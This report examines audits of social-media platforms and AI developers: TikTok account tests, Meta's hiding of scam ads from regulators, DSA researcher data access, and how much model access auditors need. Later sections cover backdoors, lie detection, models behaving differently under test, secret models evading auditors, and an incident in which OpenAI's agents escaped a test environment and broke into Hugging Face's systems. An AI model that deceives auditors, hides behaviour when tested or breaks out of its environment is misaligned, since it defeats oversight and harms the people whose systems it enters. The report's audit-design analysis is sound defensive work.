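Two accounts that behave identically still get different feeds. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran pairs of such accounts and compared the hashtags on the videos they were shown. The average overlap was only about 10%, compared with 35% in a study some three years earlier. A tester who compared one minor's account with one adult's could easily mistake this variation for an effect of age. To avoid this, testers can run several identical accounts of each kind and attribute a difference to age only if it clearly exceeds the difference between identical accounts. The TikTok advertising test had one account for each combination of age and interest, so it could not measure this variation directly. The gap for creators' promotions is probably too large to be explained by such variation, but the results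 for paid advertisements are much less certain.

The result can also depend on the choice of measure. When Mosnar and colleagues moved accounts to other countries, the feeds had almost nothing in common with those of American accounts under a strict measure of overlap. Under a looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if they shared a single hashtag, the similarity was around 65%. Testers should therefore choose their measure before they see the data.

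Findings also go out of date quickly. Earlier researchers found that following a creator influenced TikTok's recommendations most, but Mosnar and colleagues later found that watching a video for longer did. They needed about nine person-months to repeat the earlier work, partly because the published code was incomplete or missing.

The researchers also asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts, using their rights under EU data-protection law. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but most of the likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same problem. The advertising test also ran through the website, so some of its likes may never have reached the recommender. An auditor with access to the platform's logs could check directly whether they did. TikTok banned five of the accounts during the study and 15 afterwards, and in Italy it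 banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to abandon the test there.

Simulated users also differ from real ones. The accounts in the advertising test were new and had a single interest, whereas most teenagers have several interests and years of account history. Data donated by real users are more realistic, but the tester can't change one factor at a time to see its effect.

Short tests can miss effects that appear later. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, found that TikTok's "Not Interested" button was the most effective way to get rid of an unwanted topic. But once accounts stopped signalling disinterest, the topic again dominated many of their feeds. An auditor who pressed the button and checked the feed only the next day could conclude that it worked.

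Simulated accounts are most reliable when the tester already knows the right answer. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) knew that TikTok's explanation "You commented on similar videos" was false because they controlled the account and had never commented from it. They didn't need TikTok's records or a panel of reviewers to check this.

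### When the company knows the test

A company that knows how outsiders will measure it can improve its results on that measure more than it improves the service. The best-documented case involves fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and comes from internal Meta documents described in a Reuters report, republished by Carrier Management (2025). In 2024, Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser, and it knew that Japanese regulators searched its public Ad Library for scams. Staff identified the most popular search terms and celebrity names, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. According to the documents, the aim was to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

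By the end, staff were finding no scam advertisements for days at a time, and a prominent Japanese legislator praised the improvement. Japan did not introduce the requirement. Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including Europe and the United States.

Meta replied that it had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as the library, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. The deletions did protect some people. But if the regulators' search terms found 5% of all scam advertisements and Meta deleted everything those searches returned, the number of scam advertisements would fall by 5%, while a regulator who repeated the searches would see a fall of 100%. An auditor can avoid this error by drawing a random sample from the full log of advertisements, including deleted ones, for a period before the company knew about the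 test.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta had breached the DSA by failing to properly assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements. *European Commission: Meta likely broke the law by allowing scam ads* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigation indicated EU users had seen these advertisements billions of times.

Burnat and Davidson show mathematically how a platform could game a published safety score. Suppose the auditor measures the average score that a harm detector gives to the videos children see. A harmful video exists in two versions with different captions, and the detector scores one 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the platform shows only the second version instead of the first, its score falls to a ninth, although just as many children see the harmful video.

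Their solution is to group versions that mean the same thing and give each version the highest score in its group. In one of their invented catalogues, every harmful group contains a version that scores at least 0.85, but one harmful version scores only 0.10. If the auditor allows an average score of 0.20, the corrected measure guarantees that at most 0.20/0.85, or about 24%, of what children see is harmful. The original measure gives 0.20/0.10, or 200%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%.

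Burnat and Davidson tested this only on synthetic data, and they don't claim that any platform games its score this way. The guarantee also depends on the auditor knowing which versions belong together, so a platform could get around it with a new version the auditor hasn't listed.

A company can also choose its classifier to suit the test. It might train 50 classifiers with similar overall accuracy and use the one that does best on the auditor's examples. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) calls this "soft manipulation". An auditor who retrained the chosen model from the company's code and data would get the same model, and so would not detect the selection. As a defence, the paper proposes that the company register in advance how it will search for a model, so that the auditor can check whether it kept to the plan.

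Auditors can test whether a company treats audit accounts differently by running two sets of identical accounts and telling the company about only one. If the disclosed accounts see much less harmful material than the secret ones, and the gap is larger than the normal variation between identical accounts, the company is probably treating them differently. However, the secret accounts have to avoid being blocked by the platform's bot detection, and the auditor can't ask the company to exempt them without revealing them.

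## What data can researchers outside the companies obtain?

Researchers often use simulated accounts because they can't see the companies' own records. Many academics once collected millions of posts through free APIs, which let one program request data from another. Companies began to restrict these APIs after 2018, when the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023 and began charging $42,000 a month for its cheapest enterprise package. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that had let journalists and academics track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to academics and non-profit researchers but not to most journalists.

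Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two legal routes to data from designated services. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, and Article 40(4) covers data that only the company can see.

### Public data

Under Article 40(12), a company must give eligible researchers access to public data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. The researchers must study systemic risks in the EU, disclose their funding, have no commercial interests in the work and keep the data secure. They don't have to belong to a university, so campaign groups can apply. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, researchers apply directly to the company, and the regulator cannot apply for them.

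Each company therefore decides which researchers get access, and their decisions differ widely. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, summarises a September talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who said that platforms even disagree about which data are public. Elsewhere Bruns reports that X rejects about three-quarters of applications and TikTok approves about three-quarters. These rates are rough because the tracking behind them relies partly on researchers reporting the outcomes of their own applications.

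Approval to use a platform's research API doesn't guarantee complete or reliable data. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes TikTok's research API as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". A researcher who counts posts about an election through such an API could mistake missing data for a fall in interest.

Even complete public data wouldn't include posts the platform has removed, the scores its classifiers gave them, or a record of which users saw what. Researchers have to request those under Article 40(4).

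### From proposal to delivery

Article 40(4) applications go through national regulators, which the DSA calls Digital Services Coordinators. A delegated regulation that took effect in October 2025 sets out the procedure.

Researchers first have to work out what data to ask for. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial. The regulation's preamble gives more helpful examples, including histories of what users saw, results of tests of new features, and archives of moderated posts.

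The researcher then applies through an EU portal, with a separate application for each platform. Coimisiún na Meán lists seven conditions. Applicants must:

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- show that they can protect the data
- show that they need the data, and for the period requested
- study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them
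- commit to publishing the results free of charge

The regulator in the researcher's own country can make a first assessment of the application, but the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the decision. This is usually the Irish regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in 2025. The regulator making the decision has 80 working days to decide. If it approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the deadline and the conditions of access.

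The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, and it can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It can't object that the research is hostile or the question is poor. A company might still call almost any file about its recommender system a trade secret. To limit this, the DSA requires any company that objects to propose other data or another form of access that would serve the research. The regulator has 15 days to rule on the objection, and the company can then ask for mediation.

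Under the delegated act that the Council of the European Union published, the regulator also decides how the researcher will receive the data, with stricter conditions for more sensitive data. A company might send a table of monthly totals, but it would more likely keep users' viewing histories in a secure processing environment, where researchers can analyze the raw records but can't take them away.

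### The applications so far

Researchers have applied for data much less often than they had planned. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran reports that 103 researchers told the Irish regulator in a 2025 survey that they would submit 602 requests in the first year. At an even pace, they would have submitted about 335 by 19 May 2026. Regulators across the EU had received 49 requests by then, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

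They had approved none of these by mid-September 2026, according to Weller. As a result, no company had been required to hand over any data under Article 40(4), nearly 11 months after the procedure opened. In May, a Commission official had said that regulators were getting closer to granting access after a difficult start (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*).

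The best-documented decision is a rejection. Goanta, Iamnitchi and a colleague, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that the API did not reliably return, as well as reported posts, data on sharing outside TikTok and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026, the Irish regulator told them that their application did not meet five of the seven conditions.

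The regulator asked the three researchers for proof that they belonged to a research organisation. All three worked at universities, but the documents they had sent were not in English or Irish, the only languages the regulator accepts. The regulator also asked for more information about their independence, their security measures, why they needed the data and what they would publish. For security, the team had reused the standards from their successful grant applications.

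Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They treated the application like a grant proposal, although it is a request for a legal decision that could be challenged in court, and they applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data-protection officer from the start, which will be hard for a small institute. Strict checks make sense for data as sensitive as people's viewing histories, but failing full-time academics on their affiliation because of a missing translation seems to have had little benefit.

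AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin, applied in the same week for data on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. It fears that people will read the summaries without visiting the news sites they draw on, and that those sites will lose the traffic that pays for their reporting. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google to read the summary. AlgorithmWatch sent the request to the German regulator, but the Irish regulator makes the final decision. The group had already filed a request about chatbots and elections in February 2024, when Article 40(4) formally began to apply, but had to wait 20 months for a working procedure.

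Publishers can count their own visitors, but only Google knows how many searches ended without a click. Even with Google's totals, comparing searches with and without an AI summary might exaggerate how many clicks the summaries take from publishers. Google may show more summaries for simple questions, such as the boiling point of water, which would have produced few clicks anyway. The best evidence would be an experiment in which Google showed the summary to a random half of users. If Google has run one, a vetted researcher could ask for the results.

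In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that AlgorithmWatch is "already using" its vetted access to study AI Overviews. This seems mistaken, since Weller said less than two weeks later that regulators had approved no one. But they rightly point out that ChatGPT's designation will let researchers make similar requests to OpenAI.

### Researchers and auditors compared

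| | Vetted researcher | DSA auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To understand a systemic risk or judge the measures against it | To decide whether the company met its legal duties |
| Legal right | Access to the data in a request that a regulator has approved | Access to all data, staff and premises necessary for the audit |
| Breadth | One research question on one service per application | Every applicable duty, every year |
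| Publication | The researcher must publish the results, within data-protection limits | The company publishes the report and may redact it |
| Funding | Grants or donations, which the researcher must disclose | A fee from the company |

A vetted researcher doesn't risk losing a client and can spend years on a question that an auditor covers in a paragraph. For example, a researcher with records of what users saw before and after they changed their YouTube recommendation settings could measure the size of the effect, which EY's report left out. A strong result could also give the next auditor "reasonable doubts", which would make tests compulsory.

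Auditors can check things that researchers can't, such as whether a company's data are complete. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given to academics left out about half of its US users. An Italian researcher had noticed, partly by luck, that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. An auditor could have compared the dataset with Facebook's own records. DSA audits also cover compliance with Article 40, so an auditor can examine all the applications a company has turned down, while each researcher knows only about their own.

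Auditors also have a right to more kinds of information than researchers do. The DSA doesn't define "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by interpreting the word to mean only ready-made, anonymised statistics. Under that interpretation, a researcher may not get to see moderators' instructions, which an auditor can demand.

Neither researchers nor auditors can obtain data that the company never recorded or has already deleted, such as classifier scores for posts that stayed up. A platform's logs also don't show what happened to people afterwards. They may show that a girl watched 300 dieting videos in a month, but not whether she stopped eating. A researcher could find out by asking volunteers to share both their viewing histories and their health records, but an auditor checking compliance would have little reason to do so.

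### Enforcement

The European Commission has enforced the rules on public data but has had little to enforce under Article 40(4) for lack of requests to companies. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for restricting researchers' access to data. X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping, and its application process created further obstacles, according to Digital Watch's *EU targets X for breaking the Digital Services Act*.

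X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan that the Commission accepted in July. The outside audit of that plan will be an early test of whether a paid auditor can protect researchers' access. The auditor should check how many eligible researchers applied, how long they waited and whether the data they received were complete, since new terms of service alone would not show that any researcher had gained access.

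X has also gone to court to overturn the fine. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the case on X's side. A ruling could take years. The EU's General Court took until September 2025 to reject the fashion retailer Zalando's challenge to its April 2023 designation, and Zalando has since appealed (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). X still has to carry out its plan, because a court challenge doesn't suspend a company's duties unless the court orders a suspension.

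In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also breached the rules on public data. It said their burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. This finding concerns what researchers receive after approval, so TikTok's high approval rate does not refute it. When the Commission listed its actions on researchers' access in May 2026, X was still the only company it had fined. AliExpress had avoided a decision of this kind by making binding commitments. The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

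### The UK and the US

UK law does not yet require researcher access, but section 125 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government make rules on access for research into online safety. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) sets out the proposals of an expert taskforce whose report she led. Researchers who scrape public data in the public interest would get clearer guidance first and legal protection later. Users would find it easier to donate their own data. A new statutory body would eventually give researchers access to data they can't get through scraping or donation.

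The new body could spare researchers from negotiating with each platform, but Boutopoulou says that the UK still has to settle its funding, governance and technical design. Article 40(4) has started slowly, which is a reason to work on the other two routes in the meantime, though both have limits. Scraping can't recover posts that a platform removed before the researcher looked, and people who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't.

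No US federal law requires platforms to give researchers data. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would, and senators from both parties have reintroduced it, but Congress has not passed it. Researchers at American universities can apply for data under the DSA, because vetted researchers don't have to be based in the EU, but they must study risks in the EU. A team in Ohio might one day get TikTok's internal data on German teenagers this way, but it would have no legal right to the same data on teenagers in its own state.

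## How much access does an auditor of a generative model need?

An auditor of content moderation can sample and judge what users have already posted, because the platform's logs contain it. A generative system's logs don't show how it would respond to prompts that nobody has tried, so an auditor has to test the system itself. The developer usually decides how much access the auditor gets.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known argument for giving auditors more access. An auditor with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access adds all of them, including the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) summarises the objections to black-box testing: testers can try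 only a few inputs, their biases affect which ones they choose, and they may misjudge why the model gave an answer. Outside evaluators often still had only black-box access in January 2026, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

### From the public product to the weights

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays unknown |
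|---|---|---|
| Public product | What an ordinary user gets on the day of the test | Whether the model can't produce something or a safeguard stopped it |
| Programming interface (API) | How one version of the model answers thousands of prompts | Whether the finished product behaves the same way |
| Version without safety filters | What the model can do if its safeguards fail | What it could do after further training |
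| Internal signals and fine-tuning | How likely a rare answer is, and what a little more training brings out | Hidden behaviour that leaves no trace in these signals |
| Full weights | Whether the model's internal activity fits its answers | How the company uses this model and its others |
| Records, logs and interviews | What users received, and what the company knew and decided | Whatever the company concealed or never recorded |

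An auditor with an ordinary account tests the real product, with its filters and system prompt in place. However, usage limits may keep the number of prompts too small for reliable statistics, and the auditor can start only after the release. An API allows far more prompts and can give access to an unreleased version. But its results may not hold for the product, which may have instructions and filters that the API lacks.

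The developer can let the auditor test what the model can do without its safeguards by switching off the filters and supplying a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. It can also show the auditor the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. These sometimes show that a model that answered badly could have done better. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues still count this as black-box access because the auditor sees only text.

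Grey-box access makes rare answers easier to measure. If a language model would give a particular forbidden answer to a prompt once in 10,000 tries, an auditor who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and an auditor who can read these probabilities can multiply those of the words in the answer to calculate how likely it is. This works only for wordings the auditor has thought of, because the same content in other words has its own probability.

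Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on data the auditor chooses. This gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. It matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves or download its weights.

With white-box access, the auditor can read and change everything that happens inside the model. This helps the auditor search for backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone has built into a model and that appear only in certain circumstances. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), black-box tests are unlikely to find even basic backdoors, while white-box tests often can, although both face significant challenges. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model, so most of the evidence for white-box access comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

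### When deeper access helps

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the value of access in three experiments. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see.

In the first experiment, which was about fairness, the team built 1,650 simple classifiers and had auditing networks estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups. Seeing inside the classifiers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, so an auditor who has enough outputs needs little else.

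Access mattered much more when the developer cheated. In the second experiment, the developer sometimes returned the classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The researchers scored each auditing network by the probability that it would rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. Networks that received only yes-or-no answers scored 0.5 no matter how many queries they made. Networks that received all the internal layers averaged roughly 0.69.

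In the third experiment, the auditing networks had to detect lies by four open-weight language models. With 3,000 example conversations and no access to the models' internal layers, they scored 0.90. With access to one internal layer, they scored higher from only 100 examples (0.92), and 3,000 examples raised the score to 0.98. Access to more layers barely improved the results.

But even with full access and all the data, the detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from their training data. For one kind of lie, adding internal layers made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. An auditor with full access to a model might therefore still miss an unfamiliar kind of deception.

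The exact numbers probably won't carry over to a leading chatbot, because the classifiers in the first two experiments were tiny. The general pattern is more useful, which is that outputs are enough to answer many questions about outputs, but an auditor who suspects that the developer or the model is hiding something needs access to the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data discovered it, but a team with only API access did not.

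### Three thousand prompts without a failure

Even a question about outputs needs the right sample. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million prompts a day, and an auditor checks the answers to 3,000 of them, drawn at random, and finds no prohibited output. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but that could still mean up to about 10,000 failures a day.

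A larger sample lowers the limit in proportion. To lower it to 100 failures a day, the auditor would have to check about 300,000 answers and find no failures. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every prohibited output. If they recognise only 80%, the limit for the sample of 3,000 rises to 0.125%, or 12,500 failures a day.

An auditor needs the developer's usage logs because they are the only complete list of users' prompts from which to draw a random sample. An auditor who writes 3,000 prompts learns the failure rate for those prompts, which may be very different from the rate in real use. If a chatbot receives 10 million prompts a day, 1% of them ask it to edit a photograph, and 5% of those edits produce a prohibited image, there are 5,000 failures a day. An auditor who tests the chatbot only with written questions will find none of them, even after a million prompts.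 A random sample of 3,000 prompts from the logs would contain about 30 photo edits and have a 78% chance of including at least one failure.

The logs have to include the whole conversation, any uploaded files and the answer the user received, since the model may answer differently if the auditor sends the prompt again. Using real conversations also avoids the problem that some models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this problem among the weaknesses of testing only a finished model.

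Random samples are a poor way to find deliberate abuse. Someone who spends a week trying to get weapons instructions out of a chatbot sends a tiny share of its prompts, and one success could do more harm than 10,000 mildly offensive pictures. Auditors also need targeted tests for this kind of abuse.

The 0.1% limit also applies only to the combination of model, instructions and filters that produced the 3,000 answers. If the company replaces the model or loosens a filter, the old sample can't be used to set a limit on the new failure rate. Brundage and colleagues call this problem "configuration drift" and propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change.

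A new sample would quickly expose a large deterioration. If a change raised the failure rate to 0.3%, another 3,000 prompts would produce nine failures on average, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 8,000. But the auditor has to know that something has changed, which requires either a record of every update or a continuous supply of fresh logs.

### Information and time

The scale from black-box to white-box describes only access to the model itself. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues therefore add two more dimensions, information about the model and the time available to test it. The information includes the training data, the finished product's settings, the company's own test results and its safeguards. They combine the three dimensions into Access Levels.

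| | Model access | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusals or filters | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, the safeguards and their performance, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Adds word probabilities, fine-tuning and the filters' responses | Adds settings for tools and detailed descriptions of internal tests | At least 20 working days | A model with a significant jump in ability |
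| AL3 | Adds full access to the model's internal activity and its filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data and full reports of internal tests | More than 20 working days | A model whose release depends on the result |

The levels are meant to define "appropriate" access, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models calls for but does not define. Under the code, 20 working days is enough for most evaluations, but evaluators have often had less. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week.

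Extra access helps auditors little if they don't have time to use it. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed. A company that hands over thousands of pages with a five-day deadline gives the auditor less useful access than it appears to.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. For example, a complete description of the training data won't make a backdoor easy to find without access to the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues, however, found that additional examples could make up for missing internal access for Mistral, one of their four language models, though not on average across the four. A developer and an auditor could negotiate such a substitution, but neither would know beforehand whether it would work for the model being audited.

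The taxonomy covers tests for dangerous capabilities, mostly before release, and its lists of access don't include users' conversations. An auditor with AL3 access could therefore examine every weight in a chatbot but couldn't calculate how often it fails in ordinary use. The lists also omit staff interviews, which can reveal whether employees follow the written procedures. Incident files are useful too, because they record failures that the company's tests didn't predict.

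### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels cover this wider evidence. An Assurance Level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company, unlike an Access Level, which describes what an evaluator receives.

| | What it requires | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, an API to several versions of a system, some internal documents and interviews | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Procedures that exist only on paper, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
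| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least, grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use and past incidents, interviews in several departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuous work, white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | The company disclosed every training run above an agreed size | Very elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
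| AAL-4, very high | Permanent checks by several independent teams, short-notice inspections, records that reveal any tampering | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

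An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says. If the company offers its safest model for testing while its staff use a riskier one internally, the auditor may never find out. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and checks that the model on sale is the one that was tested, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

That assumption is hard to remove. To rule out secret models, an AAL-3 auditor has to account for how the company used its computing power, which Brundage and colleagues describe as technically challenging. The auditor also needs records that nobody can alter unnoticed and software that detects changes in all the company's models, and must be paid by someone other than the company. AAL-4 extends the checks to the chips, some of which auditors would take apart to look for tampering. It would probably need government involvement.

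For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues considered neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 feasible in January 2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. In the meantime, they recommended AAL-1 for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

### How far the audits of 2026 reach

Some prominent outside assessments in 2026 have taken place in developers' offices. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first "embedded" assessment of a leading developer.

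In the summer, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The researchers also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

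In both assessments, the evaluators saw internal systems or records, which is more than the API access usual in an AAL-1 audit. But both assessments were too short and narrow for AAL-2, which takes months and covers the company's practices more broadly. The OpenAI investigation lasted six days, even less than a typical AAL-1 audit. The investigators could report what they found in the records they received, but they had little ability to confirm that OpenAI had given them everything relevant.

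More recent arrangements could give auditors more access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members use company equipment in Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

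In November, Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the training and controls OpenAI applies to them or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped", meaning it has agreed limits.

Both projects may last long enough for AAL-2, but Apollo's question is much narrower than an audit of a whole company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and three other assessors but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

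OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to see where Apollo's access ended. More than 100 signatories had asked for this openness in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Without it, readers of a report that found nothing could not tell whether there was nothing to find or the evaluators had been unable to look.

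Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, so more audits should follow. The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). So far, embedded auditors have mostly examined severe risks and the companies' internal use of AI, so a parent could not learn from their work how often a chatbot gives children harmful advice.

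### The developers' concerns

Developers worry most about losing the weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters. Hurel and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, which Meta shared with approved outside researchers in February 2023. Meta had not adequately restricted access to the files, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

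Trade secrets can leak even if the weights never leave the company. A model's word probabilities can reveal details of its size and design, and training records could help a competitor build something similar. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. Sharing usage logs puts users' privacy at risk, because the logs contain their medical questions, private letters and photographs.

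An audit takes staff time and can delay a release. The model may also change during a 20-day evaluation, so the evaluators will not have tested the final product. But avoiding scrutiny can cause delays too. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had temporarily slowed its model development.

The most systematic treatment of the security risks comes from a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. With Google's support, the taskforce held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts. In its May 2026 report, Hurel and colleagues rate how much each of seven types of access contributes to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks.

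Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access because someone could use it to remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. Permission to read the weights carries a high risk of theft. Querying a model and seeing its test results carry the least risk, but still some. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the work ends make every type of access more dangerous, so the report recommends strong log-in checks and automatic expiry dates. It assigns technical protections to the developer and makes most procedures and contract terms a joint responsibility.

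The ratings are expert judgements, and most of the report's examples didn't happen during an evaluation. Some ratings depend on how the developer sets up the work. For example, an auditor who fine-tunes a separate copy of a model can't harm the public product unless someone releases that copy. The ratings cover only the risks of granting access, so they can help a developer decide how to protect its weights during an audit, but not whether the auditor needs access to them.

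### Rooms, stages and remote analysis

Working on site lets auditors see sensitive material without taking it away. The developer can provide a secure room and its own computers, escort the auditors and check their notes before they leave. Other industries do this routinely. Banks inspected by the European Central Bank, for example, give inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems.

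Evaluators can also agree not to join a competitor for some time afterwards. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that, under strict enough terms, evaluators could pose less risk to trade secrets than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

When auditors work on-site, a developer will want to record what they do on its computers, but those records could reveal their tests. Brundage and colleagues say that the developer should not be able to observe the tests, because it could then prepare its models for them. One compromise would be to let only security staff see the records and bar them from sharing test questions with the people who train the models.

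Another option is to grant access in stages. An auditor might start with an API, receive word probabilities if the first results are unclear, and see the weights only if serious doubts remain. This exposes less, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach for leading companies. But the early stages may never turn up anything that justifies deeper access. If black-box tests rarely detect backdoors, an auditor who must first find signs of one through an API will seldom get to look inside the model. Agreeing on deeper access from the start would be safer for the most capable models.

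With remote analysis, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The auditor sends a program, and the developer runs it on the model and returns only the results. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that hides data even from the machine's operator, could protect the auditor's test questions as well as the weights. The software group OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The technology must become more efficient before auditors can rely on it for the largest models.

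Remote analysis could also limit the intrusion on users' privacy in the 3,000-prompt example. The sample is 0.03% of one day's prompts, so nobody outside the company has to read the rest. The auditor would supply the random numbers that pick the prompts, the developer's servers would strip out names and contact details, and reviewers would read the sample in a secure room. To check that the log is complete, the auditor could send some prompts from ordinary accounts beforehand and see whether they appear in it.

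## What must developers of generative systems open to outsiders and publish?

Neither the EU nor any US state yet requires every leading AI developer to hire an outside auditor. Several laws impose more limited requirements, which differ in the companies and harms they cover and in how much the public can read.

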